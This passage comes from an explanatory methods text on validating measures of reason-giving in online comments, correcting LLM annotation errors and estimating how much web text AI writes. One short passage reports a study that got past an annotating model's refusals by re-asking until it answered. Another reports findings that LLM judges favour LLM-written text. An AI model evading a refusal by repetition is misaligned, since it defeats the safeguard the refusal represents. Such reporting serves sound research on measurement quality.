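| Comment length | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.20 | no | +0.30 |
| Civility score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | no | +0.10 |

The word count agrees reasonably well with the experts and separates the two forums, but it depends too much on comment length. The civility score is almost unrelated to the experts' judgments of reasons. It still separates the forums, probably because people who deliberate carefully are also more polite, so comparing forums would have been a poor test on its own. Comment length fails every test. It is also the most convenient measure, since it requires no experts, training or model, and it shows the largest rise, 0.30. A researcher who chose it for convenience could have published that rise as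 evidence that AI is making people argue more thoroughly.

Only the classifier and the LLM rating are admissible, and their estimates range from −0.05 to +0.08, so she can't say whether reason-giving became more or less common. If both measures were yes-or-no labels and about 40 percent of comments contained a reason, these estimates would correspond to a fall of about 2.5 percentage points and a rise of about 4. Only the rise would exceed the three-point limit she set for a change too small to matter. She can still report that neither admissible measure supports the much larger increases suggested by word counts and comment length.

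The true uncertainty is greater than this range because she estimated everything from samples. If experts coded only 50 comments, the 95 percent confidence interval for the LLM rating's correlation of 0.65 would run from about 0.45 to 0.79, so the true correlation might be too low to pass. With 200 comments, the interval would run from 0.56 to 0.72. Each estimated change also has its own interval. Dell and Rambachan point out that a valid confidence region has to allow for both kinds of error, which can make it wide.

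### How far to trust the range

Small changes to the thresholds can determine whether the researcher reports a rise or a fall. If she required a correlation of 0.7 with the experts, only the classifier would pass, and she would report a fall. If she kept that minimum at 0.5 but allowed a correlation of no more than 0.2 with length, only the LLM rating would pass, and she would report a rise. With both changes, no measure would pass. Anyone who knew the last column of the table could therefore pick thresholds to suit the conclusion she wanted. The researcher should fix the thresholds before estimating any change, and give her reasons.

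It can be hard to justify a particular threshold. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles and found that many came without guidance on what threshold would be meaningful. Dell and Rambachan suggest basing thresholds on earlier evidence, established benchmarks or expert judgement. Our researcher could, for instance, check how strongly two experts' scores correlate before deciding how closely a program's scores should match theirs.

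Her limit on how strongly a measure may correlate with comment length is questionable. Length correlates 0.35 with the expert coding, so the experts' scores would fail a test that allows no more than 0.3. The experts may be too impressed by long comments, or the limit may be too strict, since a longer comment has more room for a reason. Raising the limit to 0.35 would admit the same two measures, but raising it to 0.45 would also admit the word count and extend the range to +0.20.

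The range also depends on which candidate measures the researcher includes. Suppose the best possible measure, which nobody has built, would show a rise of 0.15. The range of −0.05 to +0.08 doesn't include 0.15, and a reader couldn't tell from the range that a better measure was missing. If the restrictions stay fixed, adding a candidate can widen the range but can't narrow it, so a narrow range may mean only that the researcher included few alternatives. She could ask critics of her definition to propose candidates and include those too.

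The comparison measures also need validation. If the experts reward polished prose, an LLM that does the same will agree with them and pass. The classifier was trained on human labels. If those came from the same experts, a correlation of 0.70 partly shows that the classifier has learned to imitate them, including their mistakes. Testing it on new comments would detect memorisation, but not errors the experts make consistently. Different experts, or readers who try to state the author's reason in their own words, would provide a more independent check.

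Each check relies on another measure, and the process has to stop somewhere. Dell and Rambachan's advice is to explain how one made each comparison measure, to use at least some that are widely accepted and rest on a different method, and to separate firm restrictions from exploratory ones. They prefer a few well-measured restrictions to a dense network of doubtful ones. (Even a well-tested measure can lose its validity once people start acting on it, a problem for the section on choosing among rival measures.)

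Finally, the three inequalities don't cover face or content validity. A classifier could ignore personal stories and still pass every test if such stories were rare in the comments the experts coded. Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, describes a similar problem in AI for education, where practitioners adopted validation from educational science but often reduced it to what they could test statistically, neglecting questions such as what learning is. The formal method is most useful after someone has read many comments alongside their scores.

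### Must the concept cause the scores?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject judging validity by a pattern of correlations. They propose a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand, regardless of how well the readings correlate with other things, such as ice cream sales.

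Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument. It distinguishes validity, a property of a test, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test has it. On this view, "convergent validity" and "predictive validity" are misleading names for research procedures. The dissertation also treats validity as all-or-nothing, so Cronbach and Meehl's 36 to 84 percent would describe something other than validity. Borsboom also doubts that psychology has networks precise enough to define anything, and calls what it does have "nomological sketchwork".

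This has practical consequences for our researcher. Suppose a sixth candidate scores only grammar. Before chatbots, educated commenters might have written more correctly and also given more reasons. The grammar score could then correlate with expert coding, have little to do with length, and separate the deliberation forum from the chat. It would be admissible, even though adding or removing a reason has no effect on it. Once chatbots correct everybody's grammar, the score rises sharply while reason-giving does not change.

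All three of her tests compare comments or forums with one another, but her question is about change over time. Borsboom similarly argues that an attribute can explain differences between people without describing how any one of them changes. The researcher should therefore at least repeat the tests separately on comments from before and after chatbots arrived. The grammar score would probably fail on the later comments, because it would no longer distinguish people who argue carefully from people with a good writing assistant.

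If Borsboom and colleagues are right, she should also study how reasons affect the scores, which she could do fairly cheaply with an experiment. Editors remove the reasons from several hundred comments while keeping the length, tone and grammar as similar as they can. A valid measure should give the edited comments lower scores. The editors then improve the grammar of the original comments without adding any reasons, which should not change the scores. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended deliberately changing the thing being measured and checking whether the test detects the change, but they treated such experiments as one source of evidence among many. On the causal view, these experiments are much more central to establishing validity.

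The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to satisfy. A reason in a comment is fairly concrete, and an editor can remove it. But if "epistemic health" names several things with no single underlying attribute, on this account no index of it can be valid, however well it correlates with other measures.

Defenders of the network reply that this standard is too strict. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses whether tests of language models can measure abilities such as reasoning. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, but people still find the word useful for describing and predicting what models do. A network can give such a word a meaning without settling whether it refers to anything real. Freiesleben also thinks that psychology's networks are sketchy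 because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run more tests on the same model. It is also easy to run more tests on comments, since a researcher can score them in as many ways as she likes.

The two views are easier to combine than their wording suggests. Dell and Rambachan say that their network of predictions need not be a causal account of measurement. The network can rule out bad candidates, such as comment length, with little effort. But AI can change grammar, length and tone without changing how often people give reasons, and this can break the correlations that justified accepting a measure. The editing experiment is therefore worth the extra effort for a claim about AI's effects.

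## Turning text into measurements and correcting the errors

A researcher first has to choose which texts to collect, what to count as one unit, and how to get a number from each. The resulting measure can pass every validity test and still mislabel thousands of comments. If people label a few hundred comments by hand, the researcher can estimate the measure's error and subtract it.

### Choosing texts and units

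Our researcher wants all public comments in the forum's political threads, but an archive rarely contains exactly those. By the time she downloads them, users and moderators have had five years to delete comments from 2021 and only weeks to delete those from 2026. If moderators mostly delete insults, the remaining 2021 comments will look more reasoned than the full set did at the time. Comparing copies saved within a week of posting in both years would be fairer. She also needs to remove quotations of earlier comments, or she will count the same reason twice.

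Even working out who said what can change a result. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) studied 85 YouTube interviews with four public commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio. YouTube's automatic subtitles don't identify speakers, so the interviewers' questions ran together with the answers. Once Chen removed the interviewers' words, a pattern that had seemed peculiar to Dalio appeared in all four commentators.

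The unit of measurement, which could be a sentence, a comment, a user or a month, should match the claim, because the choice can change the result. Suppose chatbots lengthen a typical comment from four sentences to eight, but it still contains one reason. The share of comments with a reason stays the same, while the share of sentences that give one halves. In Chen's data, the economist Kenneth Rogoff hedged more in months when he was more negative, with a correlation of 0.88 according to an LLM's labels. But in random samples of single sentences from all four commentators, the correlation between negativity and hedging was about 0.01. Both could be right, since a commentator can write more negative sentences and more hedged sentences in the same month without hedging the negative ones. Our researcher's claim is about whether people who comment give reasons, so she labels whole comments.

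### From words to numbers

The oldest of the common text-as-data methods uses a dictionary, or keyword lexicon, a list of words that supposedly signal the concept. A program counts how often those words appear. Anyone can inspect the list, and the method works well when particular words closely track what is being measured, such as how often people mention ChatGPT.

Counting words from a dictionary works badly when meaning depends on how words combine. Chen's dictionary included a list of words that signal certainty, such as "always" and "absolutely". In Dalio's interviews, 547 sentences contained at least one of them, but an LLM classified 223 of these as not emphatic, including 135 as hedged. Dalio's remark that he could be "never absolutely totally confident" counted as certain because "never" and "absolutely" are on the list. So did "a certain body", where "certain" means "some". Adding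 more words to the list wouldn't fix either mistake.

By word counts, Dalio also seemed more certain in months when he was more negative, with a correlation of 0.85. When Chen used the LLM's labels instead, the correlation fell to 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero over 21 months. Chen concludes that the original finding came from counting words. That is probably partly true, but the comparison exaggerates it. The formula in the paper divides a month's total count of listed words by the average length of an interview, when it should divide by the combined length of that month's interviews. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high on every list as a month with one, so any two lists will tend to rise and fall together. This would explain why negative words correlated just as strongly with hedging words. The LLM figures are shares of sentences, so they don't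 have this problem. Chen also had no human coding to check the labels against, so some of the 223 disagreements may be the LLM's mistakes.

A trained classifier learns which features go with each label in a hand-coded sample, then labels the remaining texts. This suits a well-defined concept that the researcher will measure repeatedly, since most of the work is in coding the first sample. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) re-examines a study by Card and colleagues of more than 200,000 US congressional speeches about immigration. Human coders had labelled 3,643 passages as favourable to immigrants, neutral or hostile. The classifier trained on these passages matched the human labels only about 65 percent of the time, and using its labels directly exaggerated the difference between Democrats and Republicans. A classifier can also learn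 a shortcut: if most of the reasons in our researcher's training sample are about housing, it may learn to detect the word "rent" instead of reasons.

Topic models need no labels. The researcher chooses a number of topics, say 20, and the model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, such as "rent", "landlord" and "eviction". It then estimates how much of each comment belongs to each topic. Topic models are useful for exploring an unfamiliar collection, or for checking whether a change in reason-giving only reflects commenters moving from immigration to housing. They are a poor way to measure reason-giving, because people give reasons about every subject. The researcher has to name the topics, and choosing 30 instead of 20 can produce different groups. She can test whether a topic is coherent by adding an unrelated word to its list and seeing whether readers can pick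 it out.

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar wording or meaning get similar lists. This is good for finding near-duplicates or comments on the same subject. Researchers also use the distance between embeddings to measure abstract concepts such as novelty, which is riskier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain why with a simple formula. Suppose an embedding could be split cleanly into a part c, which reflects the concept, and a part z, which reflects everything else, such as topic, style and length. The squared distance between texts i and j would then be

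‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

If the first term is 1 and the second is 9, nine-tenths of the squared distance is unrelated to the concept. In practice, researchers can't separate the two terms. Li and colleagues show that in a simplified model, where texts vary along independent dimensions such as reasons and topic, a model that mixes the dimensions fits the texts just as well as one that keeps them apart. Training on the texts alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the unmixed model. The proof covers an idealised case and doesn't show that every embedding measure fails, but it means researchers can't assume that theirs work.

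Li and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as replacing names with placeholders. Another is to have an LLM rewrite each text on the same topic but without the concept, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. In a study of AI's effects, this subtraction could remove different things in 2021 and 2026, because rewriting a human's comment changes its style as well as removing its reasons, while rewriting a chatbot's comment may leave the style much the same.

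In LLM annotation, the researcher writes a prompt containing a description of the concept and a comment to label. She needs no training sample, and a good model can recognise the reason in "rents went up after the last cap, so I'm voting no". This makes LLM annotation the most natural choice for measuring reason-giving. But rewording the prompt can change the labels, and a company can update its model without telling anyone. She should therefore save the exact version of the model, if possible by downloading it, and use the same model and prompt for both years' comments.

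### How LLM annotation goes wrong

For *Validating LLMs in social science* (July 2026), Desai, Card and Jacobs searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total. For 29 tasks, the researchers using the LLM gave no definition of the concept beyond a word or short phrase. In one case, they simply asked the LLM whether a post was offensive. Eight tasks had no validation at all, and 28 of the other 42 relied on a single kind of evidence, usually convergent. Some comparisons with human labels were very small, including one that covered only 50 of 68,000 posts.

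The model sometimes refuses to label a text. One of the 27 papers discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another kept asking until the model produced a number. If our researcher discarded comments the model refused to label, she might lose mainly the angriest arguments, which could be more common in one year than in the other.

Other errors come from the model's biases. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes models' known bias towards longer and more detailed text. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that three small models leaned towards "neutral" when classifying people's positions on abortion, although it tested them on only 280 tweets.

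Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with an LLM's. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted the LLM's conclusion as wrong if only one of the two sets of labels showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

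Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest for about 50 percent. The 31 percent is the average of the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference in the human labels. Where there was no difference, GPT-4o's labels produced a false positive in about 26 percent of cases. Where there was one, they missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models judging ideology. Better prompts accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in risk.

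This method is somewhat strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's labels give 0.06, the two results are nearly identical, but the method counts an error because they fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Errors were most common near the threshold, although they remained frequent well away from it. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

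A dishonest researcher could also try different models and prompts until one combination gives the result she wants. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 percent. Our researcher should therefore choose her model and prompt before she sees any result, and report every combination she tries.

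The models in this test came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, ran a newer test with eight downloadable models, some released later in 2025. They re-analysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 young pupils. Human graders' scores for argumentative essays had shown an improvement of 0.44 standard deviations. Scores from all eight models also showed an improvement, but a smaller one, between 0.19 and 0.35. In a second study, about whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, two of the eight models reversed the original finding.

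Neither test covers the much stronger models of late 2026, which presumably make fewer mistakes. But fewer mistakes are not always enough, because it also matters where they fall. Yang and Wang show this with a simulated drug trial in which an annotator reads patients' records for side effects. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. An annotator who gets 15 percent of records wrong at random produces an estimate of 0.62. Another gets only about 6 percent wrong, but mostly overlooks side effects in patients who took the drug, and produces an estimate of 0.37. A third is equally accurate but mostly overlooks them in the comparison group, and produces an estimate of 1.43. In a study of change over time, the groups are years, so the main risk is that the annotator makes different mistakes on texts from 2021 than on texts from 2026.

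### Estimating the error and subtracting it

Suppose an LLM marks 40 percent of 100,000 comments as giving reasons. If the researcher took its labels at face value, her 95 percent confidence interval would run from 39.7 to 40.3 percent. Instead, she draws 500 comments at random and has trained coders label them without seeing the LLM's answers. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Coders find a reason | Coders find none | Total |
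|---|---|---|---|
| LLM marks a reason | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| LLM marks none | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The 70 false positives are 14 percent of the 500 comments, and the 20 false negatives are 4 percent. The LLM therefore overstates the share by 10 percentage points, and the corrected share is 40 − 14 + 4 = 30 percent. Even the lower end of the original interval is almost ten points above this.

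To get a new interval, she gives each hand-coded comment an error of +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. The average error is 0.10 and its variance is 0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10² = 0.17. The standard error is the square root of 0.17/500, or 1.84 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.6 points either way. The share estimated by the LLM adds almost no uncertainty because it comes from 100,000 comments.

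The 500 hand-coded comments alone also give 30 percent, with a margin of 4.0 points. The LLM's 100,000 labels therefore narrow the margin about as much as 118 more hand-coded comments would. They help because they can reveal that the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the coders had found reasons in 32 percent of the sample and the LLM in 42 percent, she would know that the sample contained too many comments of the kind the LLM marks, because it marks only 40 percent of all comments. The corrected share would still be 40 − (42 − 32) = 30 percent.

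How much the LLM helps depends on its accuracy. With 3 percent false positives and 2 percent false negatives, the margin of error would be 2.0 points, and she would need about 2,100 hand-coded comments to match that without the LLM. If those error rates were 20 and 10 percent, the margin would be 4.7 points, and she would do better to ignore the LLM.

This subtraction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) improves it by first recalibrating the machine's labels. In the example, coders find a reason in 65 percent of the comments that the LLM marks as having one and in 6.7 percent of the rest. The researcher can therefore replace the LLM's yes with 0.65 and its no with 0.067. The estimate is still 30 percent (0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.067), but the margin of error shrinks from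 3.6 to about 3.1 points. In large samples, recalibration also ensures that the estimate is no less precise than one based on the hand-coded comments alone.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, applies the same idea to each comment separately. Every comment gets a corrected score:

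corrected score = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person coded the comment and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the comment would enter the hand-coded sample. In this example π is 500/100,000, so each hand-coded comment represents 200 comments. If the prediction is the LLM's label, the scores add up to 40,000 + 200 × (20 − 70) = 30,000, which is again 30 percent of the comments. In the full method, a program learns to predict the coders' labels from the LLM's labels and other information. It predicts each comment's label without using the human label for that comment.

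A single score can look absurd, such as the −199 given to a hand-coded comment that the LLM wrongly marked. But the averages are right, and the researcher can use the scores in a regression, for instance to test whether new users give fewer reasons than old ones. The method works even if the LLM is badly biased, provided that she knows each comment's probability of being selected for hand-coding and that none is zero. She can oversample long comments if she records by how much, but she can't choose comments because they look easy to code. She also shouldn't use the comments on which she refined her prompt, since the LLM will probably do better on those than on the rest.

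In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. They also tested real collections of text, including one about misinformation, where an LLM was 78 percent accurate and its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand labels removed the bias, and about 96 percent of the intervals then contained the true value.

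### Errors that change over time

If the LLM's error rates stay the same, they can make a trend look smaller but can't create one. In the example, the LLM wrongly marks a fifth of the comments without a reason as having one (70 of 350) and misses 13 percent of those that do have one (20 of 150). If the true share of comments with a reason rose from 30 to 40 percent, the share the LLM marks would rise from 40 to about 47 percent, so the researcher would see two-thirds of the real increase.

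Now suppose that the true share stays at 30 percent, but by 2026 many people have a chatbot polish their comments. Because of the smoother prose, the LLM now wrongly labels 30 percent of the comments without a reason as having one, up from 20 percent.

| Percent of all comments | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Really give a reason | 30 | 30 |
| False positives | 14 | 21 |
| False negatives | 4 | 4 |
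| LLM's share | 40 | 47 |
| Corrected with the 2021 sample only | 30 | 37 |
| Corrected with a sample from each year | 30 | 30 |

The LLM's labels show an increase of seven points, and with 100,000 comments from each year the margin of error is only 0.4 points. Correcting both years with the 2021 sample would subtract ten points from each and leave the false increase intact, so she needs a separate hand-coded sample from each year.

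The invented numbers may exaggerate the problem, but several studies suggest that LLM judges favour LLM-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), an LLM polished human-written scientific papers while preserving their content, and the average score from LLM reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found stories by people and by LLMs largely indistinguishable in quality, while an LLM judge strongly favoured the LLMs' stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several criteria. The closest case to reason-giving is a Polish legal exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025). GPT-4o and the human examiners gave AI-written answers similar marks for style, but GPT-4o rated their logic much more highly and largely overlooked weaknesses that the examiners had listed. None of these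 studies tested yes-or-no labels on short comments, and such labels may be less vulnerable to this bias than ratings of overall quality.

Text also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that writing on the web shifts strongly over time, and that a model's results on old samples poorly predict how well it will do later. In a study that runs for years, the LLM annotator may change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a way to separate changes in an LLM judge from changes in what it judges. A simpler precaution is to have the LLM relabel the same few hundred old comments every few months. Because the comments stay the same, a change in the labels means the annotator has changed.

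Human coders' standards can drift too, and polished writing may sway them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer scientific texts that an LLM had improved, especially for clarity. Our researcher should shuffle the comments from both years together and hide the dates, so that coders don't apply one standard to 2021 and another to 2026. Some will still guess which comments a chatbot helped to write. She can also ask coders to underline the reason in a comment before they answer yes, which makes it harder to give credit for good prose alone.

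### What the correction costs

With 500 hand-coded comments from each year, the researcher's estimate of the change is zero, with a margin of 5.5 points either way. She has removed a false finding, but she can't rule out a real change of three points, the smallest change she decided would matter. She would need roughly 3,400 hand-coded comments from each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size. At a minute per comment, that is about 57 hours of work per coder for each year. A funded project could pay for that, but a student might not be able to.

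Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their tests. When they mixed human and LLM labels without a correction, between 30 and 38 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed still produced a false positive. Corrections brought this down to about the intended 5 percent in the best case, but raised the share of real differences that were missed by up to 60 percentage points. In Nakamura's example from the immigration speeches, correcting the classifier's labels raised the standard error of the difference between the parties from 0.003 to 0.020. Analyses with uncorrected labels detected more differences only because their confidence intervals were far too narrow, so the real loss from correcting is smaller than these figures imply.

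More surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels without an LLM reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20 percent, lower than with any method that used an LLM. This is consistent with the guarantee that recalibration is at least as good as hand coding, because that guarantee is for large samples and Baumann and colleagues tested other corrections, including design-based supervised learning. But it suggests that someone with a small budget should spend it on human coders first. An LLM is worth adding when it is accurate enough to narrow the interval noticeably, which the researcher can check on her first few hundred hand-coded comments.

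Which error is worse depends on the purpose. If the researcher wants to claim that AI has changed how people argue, a false positive is worse, so she should use a correction or hand labels alone. If she is only looking for forums that deserve closer study, she may prefer to catch more real changes and accept some false alarms. When effects are diffuse, she will often miss real changes whatever she does, so she should publish the interval even when she finds no change.

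Correction also makes the choice of LLM less important. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual margins of error ignore the variation between models and prompts, and that this problem gets worse as the data grow. A hand-coded sample lets the researcher measure the error of whichever model and prompt she chose, so after correction a worse choice widens the confidence interval without biasing the estimate.

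### When the coders disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose the coders wrongly see a reason in 5 percent of all comments and miss one that is there in another 2 percent. The hand-coded share will be three points too high, and so will the corrected share, no matter how many comments they code. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) adds that an LLM may come to agree more with human labels without getting closer to the truth. As models improve, some of the apparent LLM errors will be mistakes by the coders.

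Human coders often disagree considerably. Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the immigration speeches, it averaged about 0.5. Even if agreement had been high, the LLM would still have needed checking, because Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often LLMs led to wrong conclusions on it.

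Better instructions help when the coders have misunderstood the definition. Our researcher can have them code 100 comments, discuss every disagreement, revise the instructions and try again on new comments. If the remaining mistakes are random, she can correct for them statistically. Nakamura shows how to do this when at least two people have coded each comment independently. The method assumes that their mistakes don't depend on the true label or on what the text says. This is doubtful for reason-giving, because most coders will find sarcasm harder than plain statements, and polished prose may mislead them all in the same way. Nakamura also provides a test of the assumption, which requires the researcher to label a small number of texts herself.

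Some disagreement will remain because some comments are borderline. "Just look at what happened in Berlin" is a reason to a reader who knows about the city's rent cap but not to one who doesn't. Dropping such comments would be a mistake, since they may be more common in one year than in the other. A majority vote keeps them but hides how uncertain they are. Instead, she could have three people code every comment in the sample and report three shares. For example, all three might find a reason in 22 percent of comments, at least two in 30 percent, and at least one in 41 percent. If all three shares rise between 2021 and 2026, the increase doesn't depend on how strictly one reads. If only the last one rises, people are writing more comments that some readers take for reasoning and others don't.

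## Estimating how much text is written with AI

Suppose our researcher finds that reasons have become more common in the comments on her forum. To judge whether AI contributed to the increase, she also needs a separate measure of how many comments people wrote with AI. If almost nobody used a chatbot to write comments, AI-written comments can't explain much of the increase.

Even when a large share of text is written with AI, that share alone doesn't show what effect the text has. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published English-language websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. In the paper's survey of US adults, 83 percent agreed that individual writing styles are giving way to a generic voice as AI text spreads. But websites were not significantly more alike in style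 in months with more AI text. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because the correlation was 0.24 and, with so few monthly samples, had to reach about 0.34 to be significant.

### What people publish and what people read

Most web pages have very few readers. Suppose 900 obscure pages get one visit each and 100 popular pages get 100 visits each, and that AI wrote 30 percent of the obscure pages and 10 percent of the popular ones. In that case, AI wrote 28 percent of the pages, but those pages get only 12 percent of the visits.

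The real web seems to be uneven in the same way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. The lowest tier is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, while the top tier includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The paper estimates that in August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6 percent in the top tier. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites. It found that AI had written most of the text on 20.9 percent of sites in a 2026 web archive, but on 13.6 percent of the sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to searches. Part of this gap may be because the searches were run earlier, in 2025.

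Browsing records, where people agree to share them, are a better guide to what people read than links and search results, which are only rough guides. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used the records of 900 US adults and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary in one month. A count of published web pages would normally miss these summaries, because the search engine produces them on request.

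### Three ways to estimate the share

The most direct method is to run each document through a detector, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote the text. Some detectors learn from texts labelled as human or AI. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, since AI text tends to be more predictable. The second kind can mistake predictable human text for AI text. For example, He and Govindan's system flagged a website that hosts the Bible, probably because the Bible appears so often in language models' training data.

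Early detectors were inaccurate, and OpenAI withdrew its own for that reason. Newer ones are much better, but even a small error rate matters when AI text is rare. If AI wrote 5 percent of websites, and a detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, about one in six flagged sites would be written by people. To reduce errors, He and Govindan combine the scores of 15 pages from each site. In their tests, this reduced the share of AI-written sites they missed from about 15 percent to 1.5 percent.

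Researchers can estimate the overall share of AI text in a collection without classifying each document. In 2024, Liang and colleagues introduced a method that treats the collection as a mixture of human and AI text and estimates the proportions from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 2 percent of abstracts that people wrote and 22 percent of abstracts that a chatbot wrote as a test. If it appears in 7 percent of this year's abstracts, the estimated AI share is (7 − 2) / (22 − 2), or 25 percent. The real method uses many words and finds the share that makes the observed pattern most likely.

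The mixture method goes wrong if the human texts under study differ from those used for comparison. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT, and it attributed 13.1 percent of review papers and 1.9 percent of other papers to AI. They still use the method, but correct for these errors and run a commercial detector alongside it. For review papers from 2025, the corrected mixture estimate is 28 percent and the detector's is 43 percent. Both estimates are lower for other papers, at 19 and 23 percent respectively, so the finding that the share is higher among review papers is more reliable than the estimate of either share.

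The third method looks for marker words such as "delve", which became much more common after ChatGPT than earlier trends predicted. Kobak and colleagues developed it on biomedical abstracts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies it to engineering. The share of abstracts containing at least one of six words, including "enhance" and "utilize", was 13.3 percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2022. Averaging this with the result for a list of rarer words gave an estimate that 15.3 percent of abstracts were AI-assisted. The method misses AI-assisted abstracts that use none of the words, and it wrongly counts abstracts by people who have picked up the words themselves, which seems to happen even in speech.

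Marker words also go out of date. "Delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people publicised it as a sign of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reports that marker words in papers from a large computing conference spiked around 2024 and then faded. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports a similar decline during 2025, which changes in the sample don't explain. On the web, Pew Research Center found that typical AI vocabulary fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 words between late 2025 and 2026, while the share of .com pages that its detector flagged rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. Anyone relying on the vocabulary count alone would have concluded that AI use was falling. The civil engineering study avoided this problem by choosing new words for 2025, and its two lists showed increases of 25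 and 29 points over 2022.

### Ten percent or thirty-five?

Pew Research Center published the study behind those web figures in August 2026. It used 49 snapshots of the public web, made by the nonprofit Common Crawl and covering January 2021 to July 2026. Pew drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each snapshot, or 490,000 in all. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted pages that scored 0.2 or more as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

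In the July 2026 crawl, 10 percent of all pages passed this threshold. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 percent did. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators because the first also includes older pages.

The second figure, 35 percent, is also less certain. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, and these aren't a random selection. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do, so the share among all recent pages could be quite different.

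To check the detector, Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial model from the same company. The totals were close, but that is partly by design, because the researchers had chosen the 0.2 threshold to bring them together. On individual pages, the two models agreed in 96 percent of cases, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.61. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa allows for agreement by chance:

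kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When AI text is rare, two detectors agree on most pages simply because neither flags them. If the two models flag equally many pages, Pew's figures imply that each flags about 54 in every 1,000. Two detectors that each flagged 54 pages at random would agree on about 898 of the 1,000. The actual models agree on 960, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.898) / (1 − 0.898), or 0.61. Of those 960 pages, both models flag 34 and neither flags the other 926. Another 40 pages are flagged by only one model, so the models agree on fewer than half of the 74 pages that at least one flags. This disagreement is a good reason not to accuse anyone of using AI based on one detector, although the estimated overall share may still be about right.

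### Correcting for false positives

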